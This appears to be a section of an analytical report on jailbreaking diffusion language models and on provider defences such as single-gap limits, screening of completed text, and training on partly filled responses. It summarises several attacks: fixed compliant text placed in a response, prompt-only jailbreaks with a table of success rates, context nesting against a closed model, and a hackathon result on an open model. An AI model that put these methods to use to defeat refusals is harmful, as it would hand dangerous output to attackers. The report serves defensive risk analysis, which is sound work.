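The evidence on prefilling is older. Wen and colleagues contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI in July 2025. Providers can withdraw prefilling with any new model, so the contrast does not show which of them still allow it in late 2026.

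### Will providers expose infilling?

Wen and colleagues present infilling as one of the main attractions of diffusion models. If customers want it, providers have a commercial reason to accept text with gaps, which also lets users attempt the attack.

Google DeepMind advertises DiffusionGemma as having "significant advantages" for in-line editing and code infilling, and Inception built a separate model for infilling. But on its late-2026 product page, Inception promotes Mercury for its speed, quality, price and easy integration. A provider can evidently sell a diffusion model without emphasizing infilling, so the commercial pressure is weaker than argued.

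Providers that offer infilling can restrict it by accepting only one gap, limiting it to code, or opening it only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Each restriction helps a little, but limiting infilling to code is probably the weakest, since DIJA also worked on three diffusion models built for programming.

They can also screen the text with a separate model that looks for harmful content. This check can run on the finished text, so Wen and colleagues' objection that parallel decoding leaves no opportunity to intervene doesn't apply. SGLang's server for DiffusionGemma sends out finished blocks of 256 tokens one at a time, so a host could check each block before the customer sees any of it.

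The screen has to check the completed sentence together with the request. If a customer submits "Beat the ____ with the sugar", the infilling service returns only "butter", which looks harmless alone. The screen can recognize the bakery's recipe only after putting the word back into its sentence. The attack studies use models as judges to do much the same job, and their verdicts differ often enough to suggest that a screen would still miss some harmful text and block some harmless text.

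It is hard to tell how much screening Inception does. It lists a content filter among the reasons its infilling service may stop generating, but it copies OpenAI's standard format, which includes the same entry. The entry provides a way to report a blocked response, but it doesn't show that Inception checks every completion.

### What restricting gaps would cost

Many ordinary uses, such as rewriting the middle of a paragraph or the body of a function, need only one gap. Autoregressive models can also fill a single gap. *Fim Endpoints*, for example, documents a similar service for Mistral's code models. A diffusion provider that accepts only one gap therefore still has a useful product, but it loses much of what distinguishes that product from autoregressive models.

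Allowing several gaps in one request matters more when the missing pieces depend on one another. For example, a form might have blanks for a product's name, material and washing instructions, and the material should affect the instructions. A diffusion model can fill all three blanks together and use the printed text between them. If each request allowed only one gap, the software would have to fill the blanks in turn, which takes longer and can lock in an early mistake.

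For forms and data records, a provider could accept a description of the desired format instead of a partly written response. Mercury 2 had such a feature, called structured outputs, in August 2026. The customer names the fields and the model writes the record. This keeps much of the convenience, but the customer still chooses some of the words in the response. If the software forces the field names into place, they act as fixed text, and a provider that bans gaps for safety would need to screen them too.

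Restricting user-placed masks and fixed text hurts free-form editing most, because a writer might keep a dozen phrases from across a page and ask for new text around them. This partly filled response would look much like those used in infilling attacks, and a description of the format could not replace it. A reasonable compromise would be to allow several gaps but screen the requests, with unscreened access only for customers the provider has checked. This seems better than a complete ban because most of the harm comes from a small number of requests, and the provider can see the whole text of each one.

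### Attacks that need only a prompt

Withholding masks and fixed text does not fully protect a model. Yamabe and Sakuma raised the rate of harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests by changing the prompt alone:

| Model | Plain request | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2.0% | 58.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| MMaDA | 79.7% | 92.7% |

The LLaDA results matter most, because MMaDA had few refusals to overcome. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that their prompts exploit the same weakness as compliant text placed in the response. If so, a filter on masks blocks the easiest way to exploit that weakness but does not fix it. However, they needed the model's weights to find these prompts, so an attacker could not run the same search on a closed model, though prompts found on one model sometimes work on another.

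Context nesting, the attack by He and colleagues, does not require access to the model's weights. It succeeded against Gemini Diffusion, which shows that a closed diffusion model can be jailbroken even when the attacker cannot place masks. The test used only ten requests, too few to estimate reliably how often the attack works.

Withholding gaps protects a model most when it already resists attacks made through ordinary prompts. On the released LLaDA, the conversational attack Crescendo succeeded nearly as often as DIJA in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, so removing DIJA would leave an attacker almost as well off. On Dream, DIJA succeeded about four times as often as context nesting, so withholding gaps would make a much larger difference.

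### Research models and deployed models

The high success rates in the attack studies show that refusals fail in research models of about 8 billion parameters, but they don't measure how much harm the answers could do. A small model may write fluent instructions that would not work, and a judge that only reads them can still count the attack as a success. An attacker also has less reason to use a weak model when stronger ones are available.

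Mercury 3 is a more serious target because a successful jailbreak could produce more accurate and useful answers. Inception reports that it is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury model, and businesses already use it for customer support and web navigation. But the jailbreak success rates for LLaDA may not apply to Mercury 3. Its safety training may be better, its customers appear to have no way to fix text in the response, and its provider can screen requests and close accounts.

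Large open models are more capable and give users full access. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, about three times as many as LLaDA, though it uses only 3.8 billion for each token. *Inception in DiffusionGemma*, a write-up of a two-day hackathon in 2026, found on 60 harmful requests that fixed text could overcome this model's refusals too. The experiment was too small to give a reliable success rate, but it shows that the weakness is not limited to models from 2025.

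Neither a mask filter nor a screen on a company's server can stop someone who runs DiffusionGemma at home. Training the model on partly filled responses would build protection into the weights. Attacks would then take more effort, although someone with enough skill and computing power could train the protection away.
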